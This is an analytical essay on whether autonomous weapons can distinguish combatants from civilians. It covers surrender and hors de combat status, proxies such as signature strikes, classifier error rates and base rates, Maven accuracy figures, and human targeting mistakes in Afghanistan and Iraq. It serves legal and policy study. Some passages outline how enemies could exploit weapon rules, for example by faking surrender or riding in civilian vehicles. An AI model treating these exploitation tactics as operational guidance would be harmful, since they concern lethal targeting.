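Article 41 of the first Protocol protects people who are hors de combat, meaning anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who can't defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. It also protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an attacker can break the rule by failing to look. Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, point out that the breach is a war crime only if the attacker knew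 the person was hors de combat.

Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. In *Targeting people*, Brehm (2019) adds that they must also be able to call off an attack to prevent disproportionate harm to civilians. Brehm notes that states generally accept these rules but that many disputes about them remain unresolved.

What an attacker can feasibly do to tell combatants from civilians depends on the attacker's position. Courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle from the trial of German generals after the Second World War. Wood gives the example of an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a man before firing. A pilot strafing the same trench can do neither, so the law requires less of the pilot.

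Applying this principle to machines could reward an army for using weapons with poor sensors. Wood replies that a weapon's limitations narrow the circumstances in which a commander may use it and excuse nothing. This reply is stronger for civilians than for wounded soldiers, because the Protocol mentions only civilians in its duty to choose weapons that minimise incidental harm.

A tank's shape reflects its military function, so a picture is strong evidence of its status. A person's status depends on a role, an intention or an act in progress, any of which may leave no visible sign and can change within seconds.

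### One man near a checkpoint

Suppose soldiers in a civil war hold a checkpoint on a farm road, and a camera shows a man with a rifle 150 metres away, walking towards them beside a wall. He could be an enemy fighter, whom they may attack. He could be a guard the village pays to protect its grain store, or a farmer who carries a rifle because everyone in the district does. The guard and the farmer are civilians unless they join the fighting. He could also be a fighter coming to surrender, whom the soldiers must not shoot once he has made that clear.

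| Cue | What a camera can register | What needs context |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Its outline, and whether it is slung or raised | Whether civilians here usually carry one |
| Armband | Its colour and position | Whether fighters wear it, or village guards, or both |
| Hand held to the ear | Probably a phone call | Whether he is reporting the soldiers' position or ringing his wife |
| Approach | Speed and direction | Whether this is his way home, and whether he has noticed the checkpoint |
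| Crouching behind the wall | The change of posture | Whether he is about to shoot or has taken fright |
| Rifle on the ground, hands up | Both movements, if nothing blocks the view | Whether he is surrendering, is a civilian obeying an order, or is luring the soldiers into the open |
| Limp | Uneven steps | Whether the injury is new, and whether he can still fight |

A good classifier could fill in the middle column, perhaps more reliably than a tired sentry at dusk, but that column doesn't distinguish the guard from the fighter. An army could give a machine some of the missing context beforehand, such as the colour of the village guards' armbands, but it couldn't include the man's reason for crouching, because he has no such reason until he crouches.

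Soldiers who can't tell whether a man is a fighter or a farmer can shout to him, fetch an interpreter who knows the village, or stay behind cover and let him come closer. Machines can do a little of this too. Wood cites claims that South Korean sentry guns can call on people to surrender and recognise several signs that they are doing so. But a farmer may well run from a gun that shouts at him, and someone then has to work out why he ran.

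If the man aims his rifle at the soldiers, they may shoot without first establishing who he is. If he does nothing hostile and they are still unsure who he is, they must treat him as a civilian and hold their fire. The law therefore covers much of this situation without requiring the soldiers to identify him, and engineers could build the same default into a machine. Waiting puts the soldiers at risk if he turns out to be a lookout for a mortar crew.

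### Whether anyone can specify the judgement in advance

*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), a briefing for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, argues that no machine could be relied on to tell combatants from civilians. Engineers would need a definition of a civilian that they could turn into a recognition algorithm, and the law doesn't contain one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

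Suchman thinks this happens because people who write rules for combat can't foresee every situation, not because they draft poorly. They count on soldiers to judge whether a rule fits the case in front of them. The designers of a program, however, have to state the conditions for each action unambiguously. Suchman also borrows a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s about American plans for missile defence. Testers can show that software meets its specification without showing that the specification suits the conditions in which an army will use it. Those conditions include an enemy who is trying to make the designers' assumptions fail.

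A classifier can learn to recognise tanks without anyone defining one, but Suchman argues that machine learning doesn't avoid the problem, because learning programs still need data in specified formats. That argument is weaker now that models accept video, speech and text together and can offer several plausible reasons why a man might be crouching behind a wall.

The need for correct training labels is a more lasting obstacle. Engineers can label a picture "tank" by looking at it, but to label a man "fighter" they would have to know whether he was one, and after many attacks nobody establishes that. Even a very capable program would lack reliable examples to learn from. It would have even fewer examples of surrender, and fewer still of faked surrender.

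Suchman's argument supports keeping people where they can perceive what is happening and ask questions, but not relying on the approval of an officer who has only a file. Suchman does not apply this argument to defensive weapons that respond to an unambiguous signal from an uninhabited device, such as an incoming missile.

Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, divides the task into observation, recognition and judgement. He thinks machines may already have surpassed people at observing and recognising, citing products such as a scanner for concealed weapons and software that reads breast X-rays. He considers their judgement much more limited, and so concludes that autonomous weapons built with the technology of the time would be unlawful.

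The division shows why a sharper camera wouldn't help the soldiers at the checkpoint. Winter's conclusion depends on what software could do in 2020, while Suchman's is meant to hold regardless of date. Software now reasons much better than it did then, but there seems to be no published test of whether it can judge people's legal status in combat.

His three abilities are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A sentry who thinks a man may be surrendering watches his hands, while a sentry who suspects an ambush watches the wall behind him, so judgement partly determines what a sentry sees. In a district where everyone is armed, even a perfect scanner for hidden weapons would reveal almost nothing about who is a combatant.

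### Suitable targets and places

Wood thinks critics misapply the rule of distinction, which applies to attacks rather than to weapons. Bombs can't tell combatants from civilians either. The commander must know what a weapon does badly and avoid using it where that would matter. Most autonomous weapons are for attacking tanks, aircraft, missiles and other objects, and correctly identifying such an object is nearly enough to establish that it is a lawful target.

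In attacks on people where both sides wear uniforms, a machine mainly has to recognise combat dress, which he says machines can already do. Where fighters dress like civilians, he would have the machine hold fire until someone does something visibly hostile, such as aiming a weapon at friendly troops. A cautious army would treat suspected lookouts and couriers as civilians until it had conclusive evidence.

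Wood convincingly answers the claim that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law, but some of the details are less reassuring. Wood counts military aircraft among the easy cases because they fly faster than airliners and carry transponders, but transponder readings helped to mislead both the crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado. Recognising a hostile act also requires knowing whom a rifle is pointed at and why, since a village guard aiming at a thief holds it much as a fighter does.

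Wood's main example is an enemy command centre next to an office block in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work in the command centre. Wood assumes that the military advantage would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably. It would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, such as a cleaner whose mop it mistakes for a rifle. Since attackers must minimise harm to civilians, Wood concludes that the commander would be obliged to use the drone.

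Critics could object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally while the drone picks them out. Wood answers that the drone is executing a process and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, so the only attack is the commander's, which is directed at the command centre. This answer is reasonable for a single building full of soldiers. But the judges in the Milošević case required attackers to distinguish people case by case, so they would presumably have objected if a commander had released the same drone into a whole district and called the district the target.

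The example is also flawed in a way that favours caution. By Wood's account, the drone identifies every soldier by uniform, so its weapon detector finds no additional soldiers and only causes civilian deaths. A commander who could switch the detector off would have to do so.

### Surrender as a signal

A surrendering soldier is still in uniform, so uniforms don't help a machine recognise surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, a paper on the ethics of this problem, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) grants that machines will be able to tell military objects from civilian ones in at least some settings. Recognising surrender is harder because the machine has to work out what people are doing, and the signals vary between countries and types of unit.

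According to Sparrow, a surrendering soldier intends three things: to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, to have the enemy perceive this, and to make it so plain that failing to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable. A sincere signal of this kind changes his status immediately, much as saying "I resign" ends a person's employment.

Wood objects that this requires too much. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the soldier has to make his intention clear and the attacker doesn't have to infer it. The recognised gestures, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands, are visible and leave the soldier much less able to fight. Wood seems to be right about the law, and a machine could learn the common gestures. But a wounded man may be able to raise only one hand, and whether that counts as clear depends on the observer.

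Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime called perfidy. Human troops may sometimes fire on people who appear to be surrendering if they have good reason to believe it is a trick. Sparrow warns that soldiers could defeat a machine that can't recognize such tricks by raising their hands whenever it approached and picking up their rifles after it left. Even if the machine recorded the trick, it would need great confidence to treat the same unit's next surrender as fake.

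An army could program the weapon to hold fire whenever someone appears to surrender. The weapon would lose some military value, and enemies would exploit the rule, but sparing fighters who fake surrender is a better error than shooting people who have given up. The alternative is to train software to recognize fake surrenders, with very few real examples to train it on.

A flying weapon can't take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrender to one might be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time if no troops are near enough to collect them. The side using the weapon could then come to suspect every surrender to a machine. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones that led them towards Ukrainian lines, but those drones had pilots who could interpret what the soldiers were doing and send troops to meet them.

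Requiring a machine to get a person's permission in doubtful cases wouldn't solve this problem. As Sparrow points out, a machine that has wrongly classified someone as still fighting won't flag the case as doubtful, so it won't request permission. To catch these errors, it would need permission before every attack, which is impossible once the communications link has failed.

This matters more the longer a weapon operates on its own. A torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes before it hits. If the ship surrendered in that time, Sparrow would call the sinking a tragedy but not a crime, provided the ship was a lawful target at launch. He describes such a weapon as on a tight leash, because a person could check for surrender just before releasing it. An underwater drone that hunts warships across a wide area is on a long leash, because nobody checks whether any particular crew has surrendered.

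A commander might calculate that the long-leash weapon is unlikely to encounter a surrendered crew. Sparrow doubts that this calculation is enough if the attacker owes precautions to the particular people about to be killed. The weapon may also come close to breaking the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, since crews might have no way to surrender to it. That depends on whether the ban requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them from deliberately denying it.

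Sparrow leaves open how reliable a machine should be. The standard could be how soldiers actually perform, including their negligence, how they perform when they make every reasonable effort, or near perfection. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure. The objection is fair, because a weapon might be very good at recognising a white flag on a ship but very bad at recognising raised hands in a wood.

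### Soldiers who cannot fight back

Umbrello and Wood draw a more radical conclusion from Article 41. They imagine a column of tanks meeting a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert during the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis have rifles, which can't hurt a tank, and no radio to report the column. They haven't surrendered and aren't wounded. Umbrello and Wood argue that the soldiers could still count as hors de combat, because they are in the tanks' power and can't affect the fight.

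If friendly infantry are walking beside the tanks, the same Iraqis become lawful targets, because they could now kill someone. Similarly, fighters in the hills who can't harm an autonomous drone flying overhead to attack an insurgent leader might be hors de combat, but they would not be if the drone were escorting commandos on the ground. On this reading, a person's status depends on which enemy he faces and what that enemy's mission is, so no fixed target profile could capture it. An invulnerable machine would also have fewer lawful targets than a vulnerable one.

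The argument relies on the words "in the power of an adverse Party", and an official ICRC commentary gives it some support by treating a defenceless enemy as hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms. But armies regularly use artillery, for instance, to attack soldiers who cannot hit back. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct response to the case of a supply train far behind the front, which an enemy may lawfully bomb. The Iraqis could also still have fought a different opponent a week later.

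Wood has since moved away from the ICRC's reading. In a 2025 article, he calls it "arguably incorrect" and argues that an enemy who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. The earlier paper is therefore a poor guide to what the law now requires. But its practical recommendation, that commanders should be able to change quickly how a weapon treats enemy soldiers, doesn't depend on that reading. An army that has just taken a city has good reason to change those settings, because many of the people it was fighting may be in its power within hours.

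### Proxies for status

People, like automated systems, rarely have direct evidence of whether someone is a combatant, so they have long relied on proxies such as uniforms. Uniforms work because the law requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians, and because soldiers choose to wear them. Fighters who can't wear a uniform must at least carry their weapons openly during an attack and while the enemy can see them preparing for it.

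Other proxies are much worse. In the free-fire zones that American forces declared in Vietnam, troops often took being there, or running, as evidence that a person was an enemy. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration counted every man of military age in a drone strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence cleared him after his death. In what officials called signature strikes, the United States used drones to attack people without knowing who they were, because their behaviour seemed to match that of militants. Suchman argues that these strikes relied on stereotypes instead of systematic intelligence, and that the unreliability of those stereotypes discredited the practice.

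Age and sex are especially poor criteria for identifying combatants. If a district has 1,000 fighters among 20,000 men of military age, a rule that treats all of those men as fighters will be wrong about 19 in every 20. A man also can't stop matching this rule, whereas a soldier can take off his uniform. Location and movement are little better when people have nowhere else to go.

A program can learn such proxies without anyone intending it. Suppose an army trains software on its records of past strikes, in which staff listed every man killed in a convoy as a fighter. The software will learn to classify men in convoys as fighters. It may then score 95 per cent in a test because the test records contain the same mistake. The score measures how closely the software's output matches the army's assumptions. If staff add that output to the records, the next version will be trained on even more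 data based on those assumptions.

War also makes civilians behave in ways that can look suspicious. People who have fled their homes sleep at different addresses, travel in groups at odd hours and change phones. Changing phones was reportedly one of the cues Lavender used. Fighters can change their habits if they learn that a pattern attracts attacks, but displaced families often can't.

Human prejudice can do the same damage, and a biased sentry can be very hard to correct. But a sentry's assumptions affect one checkpoint, and the soldier next to him may disagree, while software applies the same assumption everywhere it is used. In a large learned model, that assumption may also be difficult to find. An army can test for some of these biases by checking whether scores change when it alters only a person's age or sex in the data. It would still need reliable information about who the people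 were to learn whether the remaining cues help distinguish combatants from civilians.

### Emblems, beacons and a limit to objects

Status is hard to see, but armies could make it easier. Hospitals, ambulances and medics already display the red cross or red crescent. An emblem visible to heat cameras, or an identifying radio signal, would let a machine recognise them at night or through smoke. Sparrow suggests radio beacons for hospital ships and thinks they might also help protect hospitals and churches.

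Programming weapons to avoid protective emblems and signals would probably prevent some attacks, but an enemy could put the emblem on an ammunition lorry. Coded signals are harder to copy, though an enemy can capture the equipment that sends them. A beacon would also reveal a hospital's position to forces willing to bomb it. And people might start treating everything without a signal as a target, even though an unmarked hospital is still legally protected and most civilians would never have a beacon.

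Soldiers could carry beacons to signal surrender. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but much less so for every infantryman, and wildly implausible for insurgents. A machine would still have to recognise raised hands unless states declared the beacon the only valid way to surrender to it, in which case a soldier who had lost his beacon couldn't surrender to it. Soldiers could also abuse the system by switching a beacon on when a drone arrived and off when it left. Jamming could block a signal of surrender as well as a pilot's commands.

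John Canning, an early participant in the American policy debate, proposed that autonomous weapons should attack an enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. The ICRC also favours limiting autonomous weapons to objects. This removes the need to judge whether a man with a rifle is a combatant or a farmer, but most military objects have people in or near them. Sparrow notes that even a weak strike on a tank's gun may kill the crew, who may have surrendered.

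An enemy can exploit the limit by moving its soldiers in civilian vehicles. Wood reports that shortages have led both Russia and Ukraine to use such vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate casualties and mount assaults. If the machine's target profile excludes civilian vehicles, troops can ride past it in them unharmed. If the army widens the profile to include them, the machine is again relying on a vehicle's shape to tell combatants from civilians.

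The limit works best for objects that have no civilian equivalent and whose crews have a conventional way to surrender. Tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, and Sparrow thinks a machine might recognise that. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow finds no widely agreed signal in air combat. Wood mentions that a pilot can waggle the wings, but concedes that this is often outdated when aircraft fight beyond visual range.

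Sparrow thinks confining autonomous weapons to such settings is the most promising of the remedies he considers, but he expects it to restrict their use severely. It would rule out using them against infantry or irregular forces in towns and jungle, where he thinks surrender is hardest to recognise.

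## How often people and machines get it wrong

Even in a setting that suits it, an autonomous weapon will sometimes attack the wrong target, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often. A classifier that flags people as combatants has a hit rate, which is the share of combatants it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of civilians it flags. A commander needs both numbers, because a classifier that flagged everyone would have a perfect hit rate.

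Both rates depend on the classifier's threshold. Some civilians look more like combatants than some combatants do, so the classifier will misclassify some people at any threshold. The table uses invented numbers for a district where 1,000 people are in view and 50 of them are combatants.

| Threshold | Combatants flagged, out of 50 | Civilians flagged, out of 950 | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
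|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 285 | 15% |
| Middle | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| High | 30 | 19 | 61% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high spares 76 civilians but misses 15 more combatants, who may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence, such as data from a second sensor that measures something different.

### A classifier that is right nine times in ten

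At the middle threshold, the classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of the people in each group, but only 45 of the 140 people it flags, about a third, are combatants. The other 95 are civilians. Civilians outnumber combatants 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the civilians produces more flags than correctly flagging nine tenths of the combatants. A program that labelled everybody a civilian would be correct for 95 per cent of the 1,000 people but would find no combatants.

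Working with odds gives the same result. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given person is a combatant are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9. The odds become 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9 ÷ 28, or 32 per cent.

The share of flagged people who are combatants depends heavily on how many combatants are in view. If a classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of combatants and 90 per cent of civilians, then in a group of 1,000 people, half of them combatants, it would flag 450 combatants and 50 civilians, so 90 per cent of those flagged would be combatants. If only five of the 1,000 were combatants, the share would be about 4 per cent. An army that tests its software on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians could get the 90 per cent figure, then use the software in a market town where only about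 4 per cent of the people it flags are combatants.

Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 are combatants, and a classifier flags 45 of them along with 10 per cent of the civilians. If the army wants 95 per cent of the people flagged to be combatants, and the classifier still finds 45, it can wrongly flag only two or three of the 950 civilians. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.25 per cent, testers would need to test the classifier on about 1,200 civilians with no false flags. Even then, the result would hold only for people and places like those in the test.

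The 95 per cent target is only an illustration, and if it were met, one in 20 of the people flagged would still be a civilian. States have not agreed on how many errors are too many. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature, and finds no settled answer.

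Lavender's reported 90 per cent seems to be the share of marked names that the army judged correct. It is easy to confuse this with the share of targets and non-targets that a classifier identifies correctly. A classifier that is right about 90 per cent of each group can still be wrong about two thirds of the people it flags.

### Adding a human check

Suppose a person reviews all 140 people the classifier flagged and never rejects a real combatant. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the false positives, 19 civilians and 45 combatants remain flagged, and the combatant share rises from 32 to about 70 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent, 76 civilians remain and the share is about 37 per cent. For combatants to make up 95 per cent of those still flagged, the reviewer would have to catch 93 of the 95 false positives.

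These numbers are also illustrative, and they overstate the reviewer's accuracy, since a real reviewer would also reject some combatants. People who supervise a machine that is usually right often stop checking, which would lower the catch rate. The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer can see besides the image the software used. The software misclassified the 95 civilians as combatants, and a person studying the same image may well make the same mistake.

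A second classifier has the same limitation. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm about 40 of the combatants and 10 of the civilians, so about 80 per cent of the people it confirmed would be combatants. But if both classifiers use the same camera and learned from the same pictures, the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Published figures for machines

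Most of the public figures on real systems come from Maven, and they vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a report that, a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, writes that special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

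The two figures could both be accurate if they measure different things. Suppose drone footage shows 100 vehicles. Software that finds 80 of them but also marks 100 shadows and rocks as vehicles has a hit rate of 80 per cent, yet 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 per cent, are wrong. A supplier may prefer to quote the hit rate, while troops who have to check every detection will remember the false alarms.

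According to press reports in early 2024, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These figures are out of date because the software has changed considerably since. Later versions helped to select targets in the 2026 campaign over Iran, but published accounts of that campaign seem to include numbers of strikes and no comparable error rate.

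Accuracy can also drop sharply when the surroundings change. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where the background was thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and militaries are unlikely to have that many pictures of damaged tanks in snow when a war begins.

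Higher figures tend to come from easier tasks. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) cites a reported accuracy of 92 per cent for Chinese software that identifies American military aircraft on runways. A runway has a plain background and few objects shaped like a fighter jet. The figure doesn't show how well the software would handle decoys or painted-over outlines, or how often it would mistake a civilian aircraft for a military one.

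These figures measure only whether software can find an object or a person and label it correctly, not whether it can recognise a person's status. Bo notes that many states acknowledge that it is difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in hostilities.

Armies could measure some of these errors in exercises. Testers would assign role players to act as fighters, village guards or surrendering soldiers, then check how often the software and human sentries identified them correctly in the same scenes. But role players aren't frightened, and they behave as the scriptwriters expect, so even a good result would be weak evidence of accuracy in a real village.

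### The human record

People also make many of these mistakes. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that about half of the civilian deaths and injuries US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which troops deliberately attacked people they wrongly believed to be a military target.

In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw a group who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The post had been attacked every day for a week. None of the group wore the headscarves that women there usually wear, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across their back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

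The year before, helicopters attacked a convoy in Uruzgan province and caused 23 civilian casualties, even though a drone crew had watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. During that time, the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops they supposedly threatened. Analysts studying the video told the drone crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground never received this information. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothing, which Afghan women often wear.

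Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17 per cent) in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. Near Basra that March, two American pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and suspected they were panels marking friendly vehicles. When they asked their controller, he told them no friendly forces were near. They decided the objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked the convoy, killing a British soldier.

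CNA argues that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee a good decision. At a United Nations meeting in 2017, an observer worried that an autonomous weapon wouldn't realise that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. CNA replies that American soldiers in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed to be a threat but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

In the essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (October 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, describes making a similar mistake during a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into the firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

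Ramos still opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat, though he accepts that they may work in the open ocean or at high altitude. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his own account, all the information he had agreed, so a machine working from the same reports would probably have approved the attack too. The case therefore supports seeking an independent source of information more than it supports relying on either human or machine judgement.

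### What the human figures leave out

The finding that misidentification caused half of the casualties compares it with other causes. It is often taken as a measure of how bad soldiers are at recognising people, but an error rate would also have to count the civilians whom soldiers recognised correctly and left alone. If an army eliminated every other cause of civilian casualties, misidentification would account for all that remained, even if soldiers made no more mistakes than before.

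The missing number could be very large. Suppose 500 civilians pass a checkpoint every day and the soldiers wrongly shoot one of them in a year. Their false-positive rate is 1 in 182,500, so a list of terrible human mistakes is compatible with a low rate of error. A classifier that is wrong about a tenth of civilians would flag 50 a day. Comparing these two rates is unfair to the classifier, because soldiers also become suspicious of many people but look again or shout a question before acting. A fair test would compare final decisions to fire.

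People can also get it wrong less often. Lewis and Ilachinski of CNA measure the risk to civilians as the share of strikes that harm them. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year and continued to fall, and the rate per operation also fell when analysts could measure it. CNA attributes much of this to doing important work earlier in the targeting process, so that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure. It found no sign that the changes made missions less effective.

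Anyone who claims that a machine would do better than soldiers should compare it with well-prepared, well-informed soldiers. A machine that outperformed the soldiers at the Kunar observation post might still do worse than those same soldiers would after a month of observing when girls came out to cut grass.

Better recognition would also not prevent other kinds of mistakes. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study whose subjects include the American counterterrorism campaign, treats misidentification as one of several kinds of targeting error. Others include secondary explosions, civilians walking into the area after the weapon is on its way, and failures to notice civilians near a correctly identified target.

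### The case that machines would do better

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the law of war more reliably than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can wait for better evidence before firing, and it doesn't get frightened or want revenge. Heller (2023) adds that critics of autonomous weapons tend to imagine a soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are prone to trusting too much and sticking with their first impression. The Kunar case fits this argument well, since the soldiers expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

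In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula argues that well-designed weapons in the hands of experienced operators would improve the ethical use of force. One of the people who built Maven, who saw American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot." According to Kraus, he added that "the machine can't be worse than a human." But in the 2024 tests Maven identified 60 per cent of objects and the analysts 84 per cent, which suggests that a machine can be worse.

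Arkin's point about waiting is persuasive, because an army can risk a robot more readily than a soldier. But the benefit comes from removing the need for self-defence, which a remotely piloted machine also does. The drone crew in Uruzgan were in no danger, yet they misjudged the convoy, partly because they were trying to protect troops on the ground. There would have been just as much reason not to wait if an autonomous weapon had been protecting those troops.

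CNA proposes judging autonomous weapons by how often they attack the wrong people compared with other weapons. If they did so less often, using them might even become one of the feasible precautions that the law requires attackers to take. CNA also warns against judging a machine by whether it follows the rules. An early study found that self-driving cars were never at fault in their crashes but were five times as likely to crash as conventional cars because they didn't anticipate other people's bad driving.

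A convincing comparison of people and machines would have to give both similar missions, in similar places, with similar information and time to decide. It would have to count the combatants they missed and the civilians they spared as well as the people they wrongly attacked. It would need to establish who those people were without relying on the machine's label or the soldier's report. The enemy would also have to be free to adapt, because an enemy that learns how a classifier works will try to fool it.

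Bo doubts that humans and machines should be compared as competitors. In most armed forces, the two work together, and their errors are hard to separate. Bo cites studies in which facial recognition software was much more accurate for men than for women, and generally more accurate for people with lighter skin. If software with this bias picks out the wrong woman and an officer approves the strike, both contributed to the mistake. Comparing different ways of combining people and machines would be more useful, though it would have the same difficulty establishing the truth.

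A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer victims. Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass 70 potential targets to Ukraine on some days, and 267 on its busiest day. Software that halves the error rate but triples the number of attacks will increase the number of mistakes by half.

The case for using the same technology to stop attacks is stronger. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that would warn a crew when someone new enters the target area, when a recent picture no longer matches the one planners used to estimate the danger to civilians, or when the vehicle they are following is not the one they started with. It could also look for red crosses and red crescents, as the Australian armed forces have already tried in field experiments. Because a false alarm from such a system usually causes a delay, whereas a false positive from a weapon can kill someone, engineers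 could set the threshold low and accept many false alarms, up to the point where crews begin to ignore them.

One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed by the American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the project had not been delayed. Lewis and Ilachinski also looked at a strike in Kabul, and concluded more cautiously that such tools might have helped to avert the harm. The tools would not have prevented every mistake. In Uruzgan, the analysts had already noticed the children, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

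### Mistakes that many machines make at once

An average error rate also doesn't show how mistakes are spread over time. Suppose 100 sentries each see one farmer with a hoe every morning, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking the hoe for a rifle. Now suppose 100 copies of a program replace them. The copies make no mistakes except on one morning in a hundred, when low sunlight makes every hoe look like a rifle and all 100 get it wrong. Both arrangements average one mistake a morning.

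If the sentries' mistakes are independent, there will be three or fewer on about 98 per cent of mornings. When one sentry mistakes a hoe for a weapon, officers warn the others. The program makes no mistakes for weeks, then makes a hundred in one morning when the light is bad. If the light is bad on 1 per cent of mornings, a 30-morning trial would have about a 74 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 30) of missing it and giving the program a perfect score.

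Human errors aren't fully independent. Soldiers in one unit hear the same briefings and share the same fears, and several members of the Vincennes crew mistakenly believed that the airliner was descending. But a different crew on another ship wouldn't necessarily have made the same mistake. Copies of a program all respond to the same input in the same way, so an enemy who finds one weakness can use it against all of them.

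A shared fault is easier to repair, since engineers can correct every copy with one update, while an army has to retrain sentries one by one. It can also be easier to plan around. Some anti-tank weapons that respond to sound or ground vibration may mistake farm machinery for a tank, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, so commanders can keep them away from farms. But someone has to discover the fault first, and the models that failed in the Philippines had looked acceptable in Afghanistan.

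### Why the truth often never comes out

An army can only correct mistakes it knows about. In the Kunar case, the district police told the American unit an hour later that it had hit civilians. In February 2010, a US sniper shot a man in a ditch, thinking he was carrying a weapon, and Afghan police beside the sniper team recognised him as a local farmer. Both errors came to light quickly because someone who knew the victims was in contact with the soldiers. After an air strike in enemy territory, there may be nobody to identify the victims this way, and *Mistakes in War* criticises American investigations for relying too heavily on inadequate video.

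American and allied forces in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, originally to answer outside allegations. Lewis and Ilachinski describe the tracking as far from perfect, though analysts periodically corrected the database and used it to spot dangerous trends. In January 2011, for example, analysts noticed that rates of harm were rising in several types of operation, and headquarters made changes that brought the rates back down.

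Undiscovered mistakes make any targeting system look better than it is. Suppose an army attacks all 140 people the classifier flagged in the earlier example, 95 of whom are civilians. If investigators identify only 19 of those civilians and record everyone else as a combatant, the classifier will appear to have been right about 121 people, or 86 per cent, when it was right about only 45, or 32 per cent. The army also can't calculate the hit rate, because nobody knows how many combatants the classifier missed.

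The human record has the same gaps. Bo questions whether anyone can compare machines with people, partly because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Autonomous weapons without a radio link could widen these gaps. A soldier who shoots the wrong person may see the body, and a pilot has a recording, but the ten unconnected Ukrainian quadcopters sent back no video.

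## What limits and rules keep a person in the decision

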